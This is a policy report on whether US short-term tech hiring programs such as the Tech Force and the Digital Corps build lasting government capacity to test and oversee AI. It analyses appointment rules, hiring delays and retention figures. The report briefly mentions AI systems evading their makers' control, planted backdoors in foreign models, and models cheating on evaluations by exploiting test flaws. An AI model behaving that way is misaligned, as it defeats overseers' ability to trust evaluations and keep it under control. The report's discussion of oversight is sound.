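# Can short-term tech talent surges build lasting state capacity to oversee AI?

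## What overseeing AI requires of a government, and what a tour of duty is

A tour of duty is a period of government work, usually one to four years, with an end date known from the start. Governments use tours of duty to bring in specialists they struggle to hire permanently. When they need many specialists at once, they run a talent surge, a drive to recruit quickly and mostly on short appointments. In the United States, short appointments are now a standard way for people who understand artificial intelligence (AI) to enter federal agencies, and they typically last a year or two. It is still unclear whether a series of these appointments builds state capacity, meaning a government's ability to carry out its decisions, or produces good work that stops when the experts leave.

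The federal government has done little permanent hiring for AI expertise. The think tank Brookings, in *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), counted only 160 federal job listings for full-time roles explicitly requiring AI expertise between the start of 2025 and April 2026. In December 2025 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel agency, set out to recruit 1,000 technologists for two-year stints through a single program, the US Tech Force, according to Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for 'Tech Force' federal hiring initiative* (2025). The two figures aren't directly comparable, since one listing can fill several posts and few of the 1,000 seem likely to work on AI risk. Still, OPM is continuing to promote short-term hiring. In July 2026 it told agencies to include AI hiring in their plans for the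 next fiscal year and encouraged them to use the Tech Force, according to MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Prioritize Tech Talent in FY 2027 Hiring Plans*.

The need for overseers has grown. In September 2026, after reports of AI systems evading their makers' control, President Trump asked the leading developers to police themselves under a voluntary pact. By November the administration had not explained how it would monitor them, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the Commerce Department unit that tests the most capable models, then had $10 million a year and no permanent director.

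### The tasks of AI oversight

AI oversight means testing AI systems, checking developers' safety claims, investigating incidents and acting on the findings. The work requires several skills, and one person rarely has them all.

Testing is usually done through a model evaluation. The evaluator picks an ability that could do harm, writes tasks that stand in for it, gives the model the tools it would have in real use, runs it many times and decides what score should cause alarm. According to the NIST page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, this NIST center leads unclassified evaluations of this sort, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also examines foreign systems for backdoors, or covert behavior that someone has planted.

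Testing AI models takes both machine-learning engineers to run the tests and people who know the hazard to write them. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark (a fixed set of scored tasks) made in partnership with CAISSI to help agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry. An engineer can run such a benchmark in an afternoon, but only a chemist can judge whether a correct answer would bring anyone closer to a weapon. Evaluators also need to be suspicious of high scores, because a model can earn one by exploiting a flaw in the test. CAISSI's research blog has an entry on cheating in evaluations of AI agents, which are models that act through software tools.

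A developer's safety report describes the tests that the company ran, what they found and which safeguards it added. The official who reads it has to decide whether the evidence supports the conclusion. That includes judging, for example, whether the company tested the version it released, and whether it tried hard to bring out a dangerous ability or stopped at the model's first refusal. These are questions of experimental design and statistics, and they are much easier for someone who has run evaluations. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), argued against accepting high-stakes AI outputs on institutional faith in place of verifiable evidence. A government can apply that standard only if it employs someone who can verify the evidence.

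To investigate an incident, an investigator reconstructs from logs what the AI system did, tries to reproduce it, and works out whether the fault lay in the model, the software around it or the people in charge. The nearest existing profession is computer-security response. The investigator also needs lawyers, since the records usually belong to the company. Car safety has an established routine for much of this. According to the Associated Press report, federal researchers crash vehicles, analyze and publish the data, and set national standards. For AI, by contrast, CAISI works through voluntary agreements with developers.

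Agencies also have to check the AI they buy. Brookings found more than 3,600 AI uses in the agencies' own 2025 inventories, 445 of which the agencies classed as high-impact. More than 85% of the high-impact systems already in operation lacked some of the information on risk controls that the White House budget office requires. Contractors were involved in 72% of the fully deployed systems for which agencies disclosed the developer, so the official in charge is often checking a vendor's work. This takes both technical skill and knowledge of how the office works. Between 2024 and 2025, agencies downgraded 32 systems from the higher-risk category, including nine that the Justice Department uses in law enforcement. They justified more than half of the downgrades by saying that the AI's output was not "the principal basis" for a decision. To check that claim, someone has to find out how staff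 use the output in their daily work.

Overseeing AI is different from using it in government work. A team that builds an AI tool to speed up construction permits is using AI, however carefully, while a team that tests whether the tool wrongly rejects applicants is overseeing it. The same programmer could do either job, which makes it easy to count every technologist as a gain for oversight. LawAI's *US Tech Force*, an analysis by a legal research group, found that the program's published project types were AI implementation, application development, data modernization and digital service delivery. The list did not include evaluation and monitoring, though LawAI argued that they would fit the program well.

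### Kinds of federal appointment

The type of appointment determines how long an expert may stay and how easily an agency can end the job early. A career appointment is permanent but starts with a probationary period, normally one year, though Brookings reports that it can last three in some agencies. Before a White House order of April 2025 changed the rule, employees stayed on after probation if their manager did nothing. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Probationary and Trial Periods (Rule XI)*, the job now ends on the last day of probation unless the agency certifies, within the preceding 30 days, that keeping the person advances the public interest. OPM (2025) applied this to every probation ending on or after July 23, 2025.

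Dismissed probationers have little recourse. For dismissals on or after September 2, 2026, OPM's *Streamlining Probationary and Trial Period Appeals* limits appeals to four groups of employees and a few grounds: discrimination over party politics or marital status, and failure to follow set steps when the reason for dismissal predates the appointment. Career staff who have completed probation are safer, but less safe than they were. *OPM finalizes 'Nixonian' rule centralizing and enabling some federal firings* (Wagner, 2026) reported that OPM can now remove employees anywhere in government over suitability and conduct, with most avenues of appeal closed. *OPM finalizes rules expanding its power over RIFs, employee appeals* (Wagner, 2026) described four more regulations, issued a month later, that move several kinds of appeal from the Merit Systems Protection Board, a separate body, to OPM.

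Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Temporary and Term Employment*, a term appointment must last more than one year and can last up to four, or up to ten in fields that include engineering, mathematics and information technology. The first year is probationary, and the job ends automatically when the term does. OPM introduced the ten-year limit in 2022, reasoning in the Federal Register that technical work tends to come in projects, that technical people change employers more often, and that agencies could use longer terms in place of some contractors. An agency may make a term appointment only where its need for the person's services "is not permanent", which fits AI oversight badly because companies will keep releasing models after any given term expires.

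The excepted service consists of posts outside the normal competitive hiring process. Its Schedule A covers jobs for which competitive examination is impracticable. Paragraph (r) of that schedule, set out in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Excepted Service*, admits people on fellowships and industry exchanges for at most four years. The Tech Force uses this route because it is fast. Competitive hiring takes about 100 days, according to LawAI, and under Schedule A agencies don't have to rate and rank applicants. At the Department of Commerce, which houses CAISSI, *Human Resources (HR) Bulletin #274, FY26* (2026) sets fellowships at two years, extendable to four, with no right to a further federal job. The department can end a fellowship early for misconduct, poor performance or "administrative reasons", or because the project is finished.

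Most people in the excepted service start with a two-year trial period, the equivalent of probation (one year for veterans with hiring preference), so a two-year fellow may spend the whole term at the stage when dismissal is easiest. Schedule A fellows are also not among the four groups that can appeal to OPM. Staying on after the fellowship is hard too. The Truman Foundation's *Hiring Authority*, written for agencies that host its scholars under the same paragraph, warns that the scholars cannot move into another federal appointment without competing for it.

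On a detail, an employee of one agency works temporarily at another while keeping the original job, and the receiving agency loses the person when the detail ends. Departments set their own procedures. HHS's *Details and Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) Assignments* (2024), for example, revised the health department's time frames and approvals for details to the White House and to congressional committees.

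Universities, state governments, federally funded research centers and some nonprofits can lend staff under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, but companies cannot. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* caps a loan at two years plus a two-year extension. Either institution may end it at any time, with 30 days' notice "where possible", and it ends at once if the person stops working for the home institution. Under OPM's *Intergovernment Personnel Act* guidance, a borrowed expert may lead a project and assign work but may not rate or discipline federal staff, and the host agency should not offer the expert a permanent job. Experts who serve this way for a few years and then return to their university are the classic rotators.

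The Defense Department has its own scheme for borrowing staff from companies, the Public-Private Talent Exchange. Congress authorized it in the defense act for fiscal year 2017, and it began operating in July 2018, according to the Department of Defense (2025). Under the statute, as published by FindLaw, a loan lasts from three months to two years and can be renewed for a total of up to four years. Either side can end the loan at any time and for any reason.

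### The programs, and what can outlast them

The Presidential Innovation Fellows, founded in 2012, place experienced technologists in agencies for what the General Services Administration (GSA) calls a "yearlong tour of duty". 18F, set up inside GSA in 2014, was an in-house consultancy that took on smaller software projects for other agencies and taught them newer ways of working. The US Digital Service, founded the same year and based in the White House, sent small teams to rescue large federal projects. The US Digital Corps (2021) recruited people early in their careers, whom GSA employed and detailed to partner agencies. The AI Talent Surge followed from President Biden's executive order of October 2023. In *The AI Talent Surge* (2024), the AI and Tech Talent Task Force promised to make the surge's improvements in hiring practice permanent. The US Tech Force, announced in December 2025,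 places technologists in agencies for two years with the help of partner companies. The Office of Personnel Management's list of these partners includes the AI developers OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI.

People have doubted this model almost since the programs began. At a 2016 hearing on 18F and the Digital Service, members of Congress questioned whether short rotations from the private sector were sustainable, and one worried about teams that "parachute into the agency", fix a problem and leave (*House Oversight Probes Obama's Tech Teams*, Nextgov, 2016). Only four things can outlast a short-term expert: people who stay, knowledge passed on, tools and procedures in use, and legal authority with a budget.

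The people who stay include recruits who move into career appointments, which is called conversion, and the permanent core, the career staff who remain while others come and go. The important number is how many of them can run an evaluation or critically examine a safety report a year after a cohort has left. The cohort's peak size is a poor guide to that number.

An expert's knowledge passes to a successor through documents and through colleagues who learned by working alongside the expert. Some of it is tacit, meaning know-how that people have never written down and often could not, such as a sense of when a test result looks too good. The knowledge has passed on if the successor can do the job without calling the predecessor.

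Tools and procedures last when someone keeps using them. In July 2026, NIST launched an evaluation platform that grades AI models on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Staff who had no part in building such a platform can still use it, as long as they keep its tests hard enough for newer models. Procedures can also continue without being fully carried out. The inventories of AI uses that began under a 2020 order have continued through two changes of administration, but most entries for high-impact systems in operation are missing required information about risk.

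Legal authority is the power to obtain a model or a company's records and to act on what they reveal. Without it, a developer can withdraw from a voluntary agreement and leave even the most skilled testing team without access to the model. Agencies also need a budget to pay people to exercise that authority after the first recruits leave. The Tech Force started without such a budget. LawAI notes that agencies must fund fellows and their projects themselves, and it urged Congress to appropriate money for them.

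## How talent surges recruit, and what the recruits are hired to do

An agency usually fills a post by writing its own announcement and screening its own applicants, which is slow. In a talent surge, the government tries to speed this up. It can give agencies legal permission to skip some steps, and it can have one central office screen applicants for all of them. The AI Talent Surge of 2023 to 2024 relied mainly on the permissions and left most of the hiring to agencies. The US Tech Force also screens applicants centrally, but in its first year much of the delay came after the screening.

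### The AI Talent Surge

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on October 30, 2023, launched the surge and set up a task force to run it. According to the AI and Tech Talent Task Force's April 2024 progress report, *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government*, OPM gave agencies two hiring authorities. Direct-hire authority let an agency take a qualified applicant without rating and ranking the rest. It covered six kinds of job, including data scientist, computer scientist and program analyst. The other authority let agencies appoint temporary staff for up to four years to carry out the order. About 30% of the AI-related job announcements that followed used direct hire.

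By the end of March 2024, the government had hired at least 172 people. Agencies had recruited more than 150 of them on their own, 21 were Presidential Innovation Fellows, and one had joined the US Digital Service. The fellowship programs and the Digital Service planned to hire another 72 by the end of August, most in the US Digital Corps. Later totals fit that plan. Government Executive's *Agencies get creative to recruit AI experts* reported more than 200 hires in July 2024, and LawAI puts the total for the surge's first year at about 250.

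These totals are a loose measure of AI expertise. They include "AI-enabling" roles, such as lawyers, product managers and technical recruiters. Of the 114 people the Innovation Fellows and the Digital Corps expected to hire in 2024, the task force classed 35 as AI specialists and 51 as AI-enabling. Agencies supplied their own figures. The task force did not separate temporary posts from permanent ones, so the totals can't show how many people were on a tour of duty.

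The recruits went to more than 15 agencies. The Department of Homeland Security planned an AI Corps of 50 to work on border security, air travel and cyber defense, and to combat child sexual exploitation. The Digital Service helped the Department of Veterans Affairs recruit AI staff, and helped Homeland Security set up three trials of generative AI.

The Innovation Fellows and the Digital Corps received more than 2,500 applications for AI-related roles in the two weeks after the order. Agencies outside the Defense Department planned over 500 further hires through fiscal year 2025 and said they needed 350 more to meet current needs. Funding was less certain than the supply of applicants, and the task force's first recommendation was that Congress pay for AI staff. It pointed to the president's budget request, which included $20 million for the Digital Service and $8 million for digital teams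 at eleven agencies.

### How the Tech Force hires

OPM set the Tech Force's first cohort at 1,000 people on two-year terms, which agencies can extend to four. Most recruits enter at GS-14, the second-highest grade on the main federal pay scale, and earn between $150,000 and $200,000, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026). The Digital Corps starts its Washington fellows at $86,000. Fortune (2025) reported at the launch that the Tech Force required no degree or minimum work experience. But the software engineering listing on USAJOBS, the federal jobs site, required a year of relevant experience, which could include internships, volunteering and student organizations. A person familiar with the program told Nextgov/FCW that the candidates lacked the experience typical of a GS-14.

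Tech Force hires under Schedule A, a legal authority that should make hiring quick. But OPM still advertises the posts and applies veterans' preference, according to *U.S. Tech Force Fellowship Program* (2026), the Department of Commerce's bulletin on the terms of its fellowships. Schedule A also confused agencies' personnel offices. They normally give laid-off federal employees priority for openings, for example, and OPM's director, Scott Kupor, had to explain that this rule doesn't cover Tech Force posts.

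OPM does the first screening. Applicants take a 90-minute coding test run by a contractor, personnel specialists review a two-page résumé, and those who pass go on to interviews. Partner companies can also nominate their own employees, but the hiring department has to examine nominees' possible conflicts of interest before appointing them. About 35,000 people expressed interest in the program early in 2026, and just under 10,000 had applied by March, according to Federal News Network's *OPM releases first round of Tech Force candidates*.

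OPM then puts the successful candidates on a shared certificate, a list from which many agencies can hire without repeating the screening. It released the first two lists in March. Kupor (2026) told agency heads on June 2, in *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions*, that the Tech Force lists held 431 software engineers, 271 project managers and 209 data analysts. Many agencies had little experience hiring from a central list.

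The pace of hiring now depends on each agency, which can hold its own interviews before making an offer. Kupor's memo listed the usual causes of delay: finding interview panelists, classifying the job, confirming funding, starting the security check and having enough staff to onboard recruits. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) was only reaching background checks in late May, after overhauling its hiring process, according to FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program* (2026). Its chief information officer, Eric Sidle, was impressed by the candidates and would have liked to hire 50 to 100 of them.

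Funding can delay an offer because the Tech Force has no money of its own for salaries. An agency that hires one fellow at $150,000 a year has to find $300,000 over two years, plus benefits and project costs, in a budget it drew up before the program existed. LawAI warned that this could delay the launch at agencies unable to find the money quickly, and that agencies would differ widely in how much they were willing to spend.

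After making a tentative offer, the agency investigates the candidate's background. Some posts also require a security clearance, which takes two to six months or more for an average new hire. The law doesn't require this wait, and LawAI notes that some political appointees have received clearances within days. Agencies can also grant an interim clearance, which lets a recruit start work before the final decision. They use this option unevenly, and LawAI suggests that they may overestimate the risk that the recruit will be denied a final clearance.

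### The hiring count and the reasons for delay

At the launch, OPM aimed for 1,000 hires by the end of March 2026, Federal News Network reported. Its own timetable made that impossible, because the first USAJOBS listing scheduled agencies' interviews and selections to begin in April. The first fellow started in early May, at OPM itself. By May 27 the program had made about 200 hires, but only about 10 people had started work. The number at work rose to about 60 in June and about 500 by November 17, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). Eleven months after the launch, that was half the goal and far fewer than the 16,500-plus people in IT roles the government had lost between January 2025 and May 2026.

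The spring figures suggest delays both in hiring candidates and in getting them started. OPM had offered agencies more than 700 names by mid-April, so six weeks later most candidates on the lists still had no job, and nearly all of those who had one were waiting to start.

Officials mostly blamed the delays on the agencies' procedures. Sidle said the delays weren't OPM's fault, because agency personnel offices were balancing the program against other priorities. Dawn Zimmer, the Energy Department's chief information officer, said that bringing people in remained slow even when the Tech Force supplied the candidates. Pete Waterman, who directs the government's program for approving cloud services, instead wrote in an August LinkedIn post that veterans' preference had made the hiring difficult. He was temporarily placed on administrative leave because of the post. Later Tech Force listings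 place qualified veterans with preference ahead of other candidates. Asked about the pace, OPM said that it was hiring on a rolling basis, as quickly as possible, and that "we are going to hit our goal".

The Presidential Management Fellows, an older early-career program covering many disciplines, shows the risk of having a central office select people whom agencies may then decline to hire. OPM chose the finalists, and agencies picked from its list. OPM named 825 finalists for 2024. According to LawAI, an average of half the finalists found no federal post over the ten years before the program ended in 2025. Agencies had to pay OPM $8,000 for each finalist they hired, which seems to have deterred some agencies, and long waits may have driven finalists to other jobs. The government paid to find and test many people it never hired, and those people lost months in the process.

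It is too early to say whether the Tech Force will do better. It has 500 engineers at work, and the June lists had 911 names, but these figures don't give a placement rate because OPM has run more recruitment rounds since. The Digital Corps avoided the problem by having GSA employ the fellows and match them with agencies, but its 2024 cohort had only 70 people. LawAI suggested that OPM try something similar on a larger scale, modeled on the system that assigns new doctors to hospitals.

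Under the Biden administration, OPM and seven agencies hired roughly 5,000 people for infrastructure work through pooled hiring. FAS's *Successful Pooled Hiring Starts With Diving the Deep End*, by a former White House budget official, calls the method's overall record uneven. OPM is expanding it anyway, and for fiscal year 2027 it expects agencies to make at least 60% of their outside competitive hires from shared certificates, MeriTalk reported.

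### Versions for defense and space

OPM has also begun to recruit for single departments, which eases the matching problem because applicants know roughly where they will work. One such program, NASA Force, opened in March 2026 and first recruited aerospace engineers for two-year terms, according to Space Connect. More than 4,000 people had left NASA in 2025, which Flying magazine linked to early retirements, buyouts and layoffs.

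War Force followed in the summer, for what the administration calls the Department of War. OPM's *War Force to Recruit Top Engineers to Enhance American Military Technological Dominance* describes a campaign to attract hundreds of applicants who would work inside military units, deploying software including frontier AI, the most capable current models. MeriTalk reports pay of $125,776 to $197,200. Every recruit must be eligible for a Secret or Top Secret clearance, so War Force can't avoid the slow clearance process by choosing less sensitive posts. In November Kupor said more department-specific efforts would follow.

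### Overseeing AI or deploying it

There is no public count of how many recruits in either surge oversee AI. The AI Talent Surge had three stated priorities: using AI in government, building the capacity to regulate it, and strengthening research. The AI and Tech Talent Task Force did not say how many people were hired for each. In its letter to the president, the task force credited recruits with writing policy for the government's own use of AI and with informing projects on the electrical grid and construction permits. It described the safety of powerful models as something they would work on in the future. Government Executive reported that the hires would generally write AI policy and help agencies use the technology.

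Writing policy is part of governing AI, but it doesn't require testing AI systems. The task force surveyed 161 federal employees at 36 agencies, and about half said they had no access to the data, software or computing power needed to build, test or audit AI.

The Tech Force leans further toward deployment. Three USAJOBS listings, for software engineers, cybersecurity specialists and War Force engineers, describe the work in some detail, as does the bulletin from the Department of Commerce. Commerce is the most likely place for oversight posts because some of its staff already test frontier models.

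| Post | Main work | Closest duty to AI oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineer | Plan, build and test applications | Evaluate vendors' products |
| Cybersecurity specialist | Protect agency systems | Investigate security incidents |
| War Force engineer | Put software and AI into military use | Add automated tests to software projects |
| Commerce Department fellow | Build software, data systems and AI | Develop governance frameworks for AI |

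None of the four descriptions mentions testing frontier models or checking a developer's safety claims, though none rules out such work. At Commerce, the head of each bureau sets the fellows' assignments, so a fellow could join the staff who test models. The cybersecurity recruits' skills would also be useful in investigating an AI incident. But OPM's coding test measures programming, and a good programmer may never have designed an experiment or judged whether a company's evidence supports its conclusion. An agency that wants those skills has to look for them in its own interviews.

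Officials have described the Tech Force almost entirely as a way to build and use technology. OPM's *What They're Saying* (2025) collects statements from twelve government leaders praising the program at its launch, and none of them mentions testing AI models or supervising the companies that make them. In a story carried by Egypt Independent, Kupor's early examples of projects were AI for drones and other weapons, a platform for the children's savings scheme Trump Accounts, and better intelligence at the State Department. At OPM, he planned to have fellows look for fraud in federal employees' health insurance. HUD wanted its recruits to work on modernization.

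Some of this work could still help with oversight. An engineer who has installed a model in a benefits office knows how staff use its output and where it goes wrong, and an agency needs that knowledge to check the AI it has bought. But the agency would have to assign the engineer to do that checking and allow time away from the next deployment. Recruits whose main job is to oversee AI are probably a small minority of the Tech Force, based on the published evidence.

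OPM's figures can't show whether Tech Force recruits test AI models or deploy them. The three Tech Force pools in June fell under one federal occupation code, information technology management, which could cover both jobs. In the June memo, Kupor told agencies to track selections, offers, refusals, hiring times and obstacles. The list did not include what the recruits work on.

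## How many stay when the term ends

If hiring is steady, the size of a team that relies on short appointments equals the number of people it hires each year multiplied by their average stay in years. An office that hires 15 people a year for two years each has 30 on staff. If each person stayed only one year, the office would have to hire 30 people a year to stay the same size.

New recruits spend the first part of their stay learning the job, so shorter stays leave less time for productive work. Suppose a recruit takes six months to learn the agency's systems, get access to its data and find out who makes the decisions. An office that hires 15 people a year for two years each then has an average of 22.5 productive people (15 × 1.5), while one that hires 30 a year for one year each has 15 (30 × 0.5), although both pay 30 salaries. Longer stays also add more productive people than extra hiring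 does. Doubling the first office's intake to 30 a year would give it 45 productive people, while doubling the stay to four years would give it 52.5, and either change would raise the payroll to 60.

The six months are an illustration, but some former fellows have called even a full year too short. Tyrone Grandison, who spent a year as a Presidential Innovation Fellow at the Labor Department and the Census Bureau, told FedScoop that he stayed in government because "a year is not long enough to see the effects of impact". Job hunting also takes up part of the term. According to FedManager's *New Report Explores Early Innovation Fellowship Programs and Government Employment Outcomes*, which summarizes research by Sarah Schacht, fellows who want another government job should start looking six to eight months before the fellowship ends, which means by the sixth month of a one-year fellowship.

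Figures from the US Digital Service (USDS) allow a check of the headcount formula. In 2024 USDS reported that it had hired more than 700 people since 2014 and had 230 serving. If its headcount had grown in a straight line from zero, its staff would have worked about 1,150 person-years in that decade, or 1.6 years per hire. That fits what USDS said in 2021, when it told applicants that tours could last up to four years but most people served one or two. The check is rough because growth was surely uneven and the 700 may include people USDS recruited for other agencies.

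A talent surge brings in one large cohort instead of a steady flow, so the useful question is how many of that cohort are left after a given time. For a cohort with two-year terms, the number on staff t years after hiring is

H × c × (1 − a)^(t − 2), for t of at least 2,

where H is the number hired, c is the share who move into lasting government jobs at the end of the term, and a is the share of those who leave in each later year. Take a cohort of 500, about the number of Tech Force engineers at work in November 2026, and assume yearly attrition of 10%. If 95% convert, 475 people stay at first, and after three years of attrition (five years after hiring) about 346 remain. If 10% convert, 50 people stay at first and about 36 remain.

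The 10% attrition rate is an assumption, and the official data for 2025 are a poor substitute. According to MeriTalk, OPM reported that more than 17,000 people in IT management or telecommunications roles left the government that year, but this is a count, not a rate. The year was also exceptional, with more than half of them leaving through the deferred resignation program. The result doesn't depend much on the rate chosen. With attrition of 5%, the two cohorts would number 407 and 43 after five years, and with 15% they would number 292 and 31. Attrition would have to exceed 57% a year before the cohort with high conversion shrank to 36 people. The number who stay therefore depends far more on what happens in the few months around the end of the term than on ordinary turnover afterward.

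### Early-career programs

The US Digital Corps has published the highest conversion rates of any recent technology program. When its first class graduated in June 2024, GSA reported that 97% had stayed for the full two years and that 95% of the graduates planned to take career posts, spread over 15 agencies. The class began with 38 people (U.S. Digital Corps, *Navigating the civic tech terrain*, 2024), so each person accounts for 2.6 percentage points. The percentages probably mean that 37 people graduated and 35 of them planned to stay, which is 92% of those who entered. The formula should use this lower figure because people who leave before graduation don't join the permanent staff either.

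The 95% figure originally described what graduates intended to do, but later announcements presented it as a result. In August 2024, GSA (2024) wrote that 95% of the graduates "chose to remain" in the federal government. Later that month, U.S. Digital Corps' *On USDC's third anniversary, Fellows from all three cohorts reflect* (2024) called the same number a "conversion rate". All 35 may well have followed through, and at least one was already working at the State Department by graduation. But neither announcement gave a new count, and two months is too short to show much about retention.

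The second class had 48 fellows, according to ExecutiveGov's *GSA Brings Nearly 50 New Fellows Into Government via US Digital Corps*. Their two years ended in 2025, when agencies were shedding staff, and GSA does not appear to have published how many stayed. That figure would show how well conversion works when agencies aren't hiring.

The program's director reported that 87% of the 71 fellows who graduated in July 2026 were continuing in full-time government roles (Kuang (2026), in *Celebrating the largest-ever U.S. Digital Corps graduating cohort*). That is about 62 people. Some of the others were going to the private sector, according to Nextgov/FCW's *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*. The rate is impressive given the year the federal workforce had just had, and the drop from 95% could easily be due to chance in classes this small.

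The share of original recruits that the 62 represent is harder to determine. Only 70 people joined in 2024, so the 71 graduates can't all have come from that intake. MeriTalk reports that fellows typically serve about two and a half years, which suggests that some joined earlier and finished late. The 87% also leaves out anyone who quit or lost their job before graduation. If many left in 2025, the share of entrants who stayed could be well below 87%. A "full-time role" may also be another term appointment.

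The 2024 class matters most for AI because more than 40 of its recruits were due to work on AI-related projects under the AI Talent Surge. GSA did not break down the 87% by type of work. The rate could be lower for the AI recruits, because AI specialists have better-paid options outside government than designers do.

The Presidential Management Fellows, the older program for people with graduate degrees, had similar reported results. Partnership for Public Service's *The Presidential Management Fellows Program* (2014) surveyed the class of 2011 after its two-year term. Of the 101 fellows who answered, 87 had been offered a permanent federal job and 83 had accepted, a conversion rate of 82%. But the class had 470 members, so the true rate could be anywhere from 18%, if everyone who didn't answer had left government, to 96%, if they had all stayed. Fellows who stayed were probably easier to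 reach and more willing to answer.

Only about half the finalists started a term. *Elevate and Strengthen the Presidential Management Fellows Program* (Corrin, Morrissey and Fabian, 2024) reports that agencies had appointed about 10% of the 2024 finalists halfway through the year they had to find a post. If 82% of appointed fellows converted, about 41 of every 100 finalists would have ended up in permanent federal jobs.

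People who convert don't necessarily stay for a career. Brookings (2016) published a critique arguing that the internship program the Presidential Management Fellows replaced might be "inherently flawed" as a way to meet long-term needs. The program assumed that two years of training would turn promising graduates into future senior managers, but public servants were choosing to change jobs and sectors.

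### Experienced technologists

People who join government mid-career seem to leave much more often. Schacht traced 438 former fellows of three programs: the Presidential Innovation Fellows and two run by nonprofits, Code for America and Fuse Corps. Two jobs after the fellowship, 76 of them (17%) were working in government. The share was slightly higher among the Innovation Fellows, at 20%. About a fifth of all the fellows had become government vendors within two years.

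The Presidential Innovation Fellows program gave a much higher number in March 2025, when it reported that more than 50% of its alumni had continued in government or returned to it (*Presidential Innovation Fellow alumni continue their careers within the federal government*, 2025). Both figures can be right, because they measure different things. The program's figure includes an alumnus who took a federal job for one year and then joined a company, as well as one who left and came back years later. Schacht's measure would usually miss the first, and it could miss the second if they returned after her study. She covered fellows up to 2019, while the program's count runs to 2025.

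Schacht's data also have weaknesses. Because the government doesn't track former fellows, she relied on LinkedIn, public résumés and what the fellows themselves reported, and she could not find a "surprising number" of them online within a year of their leaving. Some of them may have taken government jobs that keep them out of public view. Even so, her figure is closer to what an agency needs for staffing, which is the number of people at work on a given date. A count of everyone who ever stayed or returned will always be larger.

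Few people who left the US Digital Service appear to have stayed in government. The unit had hired more than 700 people, and 230 were still serving in 2024, so about 470 had left. It knew of more than 50 alumni who had taken new federal roles, or roughly 11% of those who left. That figure may be too low, since the unit could have lost touch with some alumni, and it excludes whatever departing staff achieved through the people they had trained. But the unit was never meant to keep its recruits. Now called the US DOGE Service, it still limits tours to four years, according to its *How we work*.

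Several things could explain the gap between these programs and the Digital Corps. The Digital Corps presents itself as a way into a government career, while the Digital Service and the Innovation Fellows advertise a tour of duty, which attracts people who want a break from their usual work. Schacht suggested this, along with exhaustion and late job searches, but did not test any of these explanations. Seniority probably matters too. Innovation Fellows serve at GS-15, the top grade, which has fewer permanent posts than the grades where recent graduates start. Experienced engineers also have established careers to go back to.

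### Congress and science policy

TechCongress, a nonprofit that places technologists in congressional offices, had placed 130 fellows by December 2025, and 35 of them (27%) had become full-time congressional staff, according to its *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025). Earlier press reports put the number at 15 or about 20 of the first 65 fellows (23% to 31%). TechCongress hoped that a third of its fellows would become staffers, and it reached that share in 2025, when 5 of 14 did.

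The total of 35 appears to be cumulative, so it may include people who have since left Congress. Using a broader measure, TechCongress reported on a job board that over two-thirds of its fellows stay in the public sector. An agency or a university could benefit from fellows who leave Congress, but the congressional office that trained them no longer has their help.

The Science & Technology Policy Fellowships (STPF) run by the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) are much larger. They have placed scientists in government for yearlong assignments since 1973, and the class of 2024–25 had 281 fellows, according to AAAS's *Program History*. About half of each class remains "in the policy arena", while a quarter return to their previous field and another quarter try something new (STPF's *Alumni Career & Peer Support Resources*). The policy arena includes think tanks, scientific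 societies and companies' policy offices, so at most about half stay in government, not counting anyone in the other groups who works there as a scientist.

### Scholarships that require government service

Under CyberCorps, by contrast, the National Science Foundation (NSF) pays for a student's cybersecurity degree, and the graduate must then work in a qualifying job, usually in government, for as long as the scholarship lasted. More than 5,300 students have graduated from the program since 2001, according to NSF's *SFS biennial reports*.

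The service requirement guarantees a minimum stay, but nobody has reliable figures on what happens afterward. GAO's *Cybersecurity Workforce* (2022), a review by Congress's audit office, found that the program had spent about $621 million on 4,707 recipients, or roughly $132,000 each. The law requires NSF to report how long recipients stay in their first jobs. OPM surveyed recipients to find out, but only 32% to 50% responded. OPM also collected proof of employment only at the start and end of the required service, though the law required it every year.

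The service requirement also works only if agencies have jobs to offer, and it doesn't oblige them to hire. Route Fifty's *CyberCorps talent pipeline buckles under Trump hiring freezes* (2025) reported that when agencies reversed hiring in 2025, graduates who could not find qualifying work faced having to repay their scholarships as debt.

OPM has similar gaps in its data on its own early-career programs. It used 14 surveys to follow the Presidential Management Fellows and the agencies that hosted them, according to GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2025). But the fellows made up about 3% of the people hired through those programs, and OPM had not surveyed the interns and recent graduates who made up the rest.

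### How many would have joined anyway

A high conversion rate can overstate a program's effect, because people who apply for government fellowships already want to work in government. *Getting Your Foot in the Door* (Linos, Sciepura and Wall, 2025) provides the best evidence on this. It compares fellows with people who reached the last stage of selection but did not become fellows. The study covered 2,141 people in 17 cohorts of four programs: the Presidential Management Fellows, Foster America, Govern For America and the Public Rights Project. The researchers used public professional profiles to trace each person's jobs from ten years before they applied to up to nine years after.

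The study used difference-in-differences, subtracting the rise in government employment among finalists from the rise among fellows after the program, over the same period. This removes the effect of any lasting difference between the two groups, such as fellows always having been more interested in public service. In the year after the fellowship, fellows were 30 percentage points more likely than finalists to hold a government job. The gap narrowed with time but was still significant eight years after the fellowship began.

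About 57% of finalists worked in government at some point in the years after the fellowship period, even without the fellowship, though they were more likely than fellows to work in universities, professional services and private companies. If the Tech Force had the same effect as these programs, about 150 more people from a cohort of 500 would work in government the year after their terms than if all 500 had been turned away. The total number in government would be higher, since some of the 500 would have found government jobs without the program.

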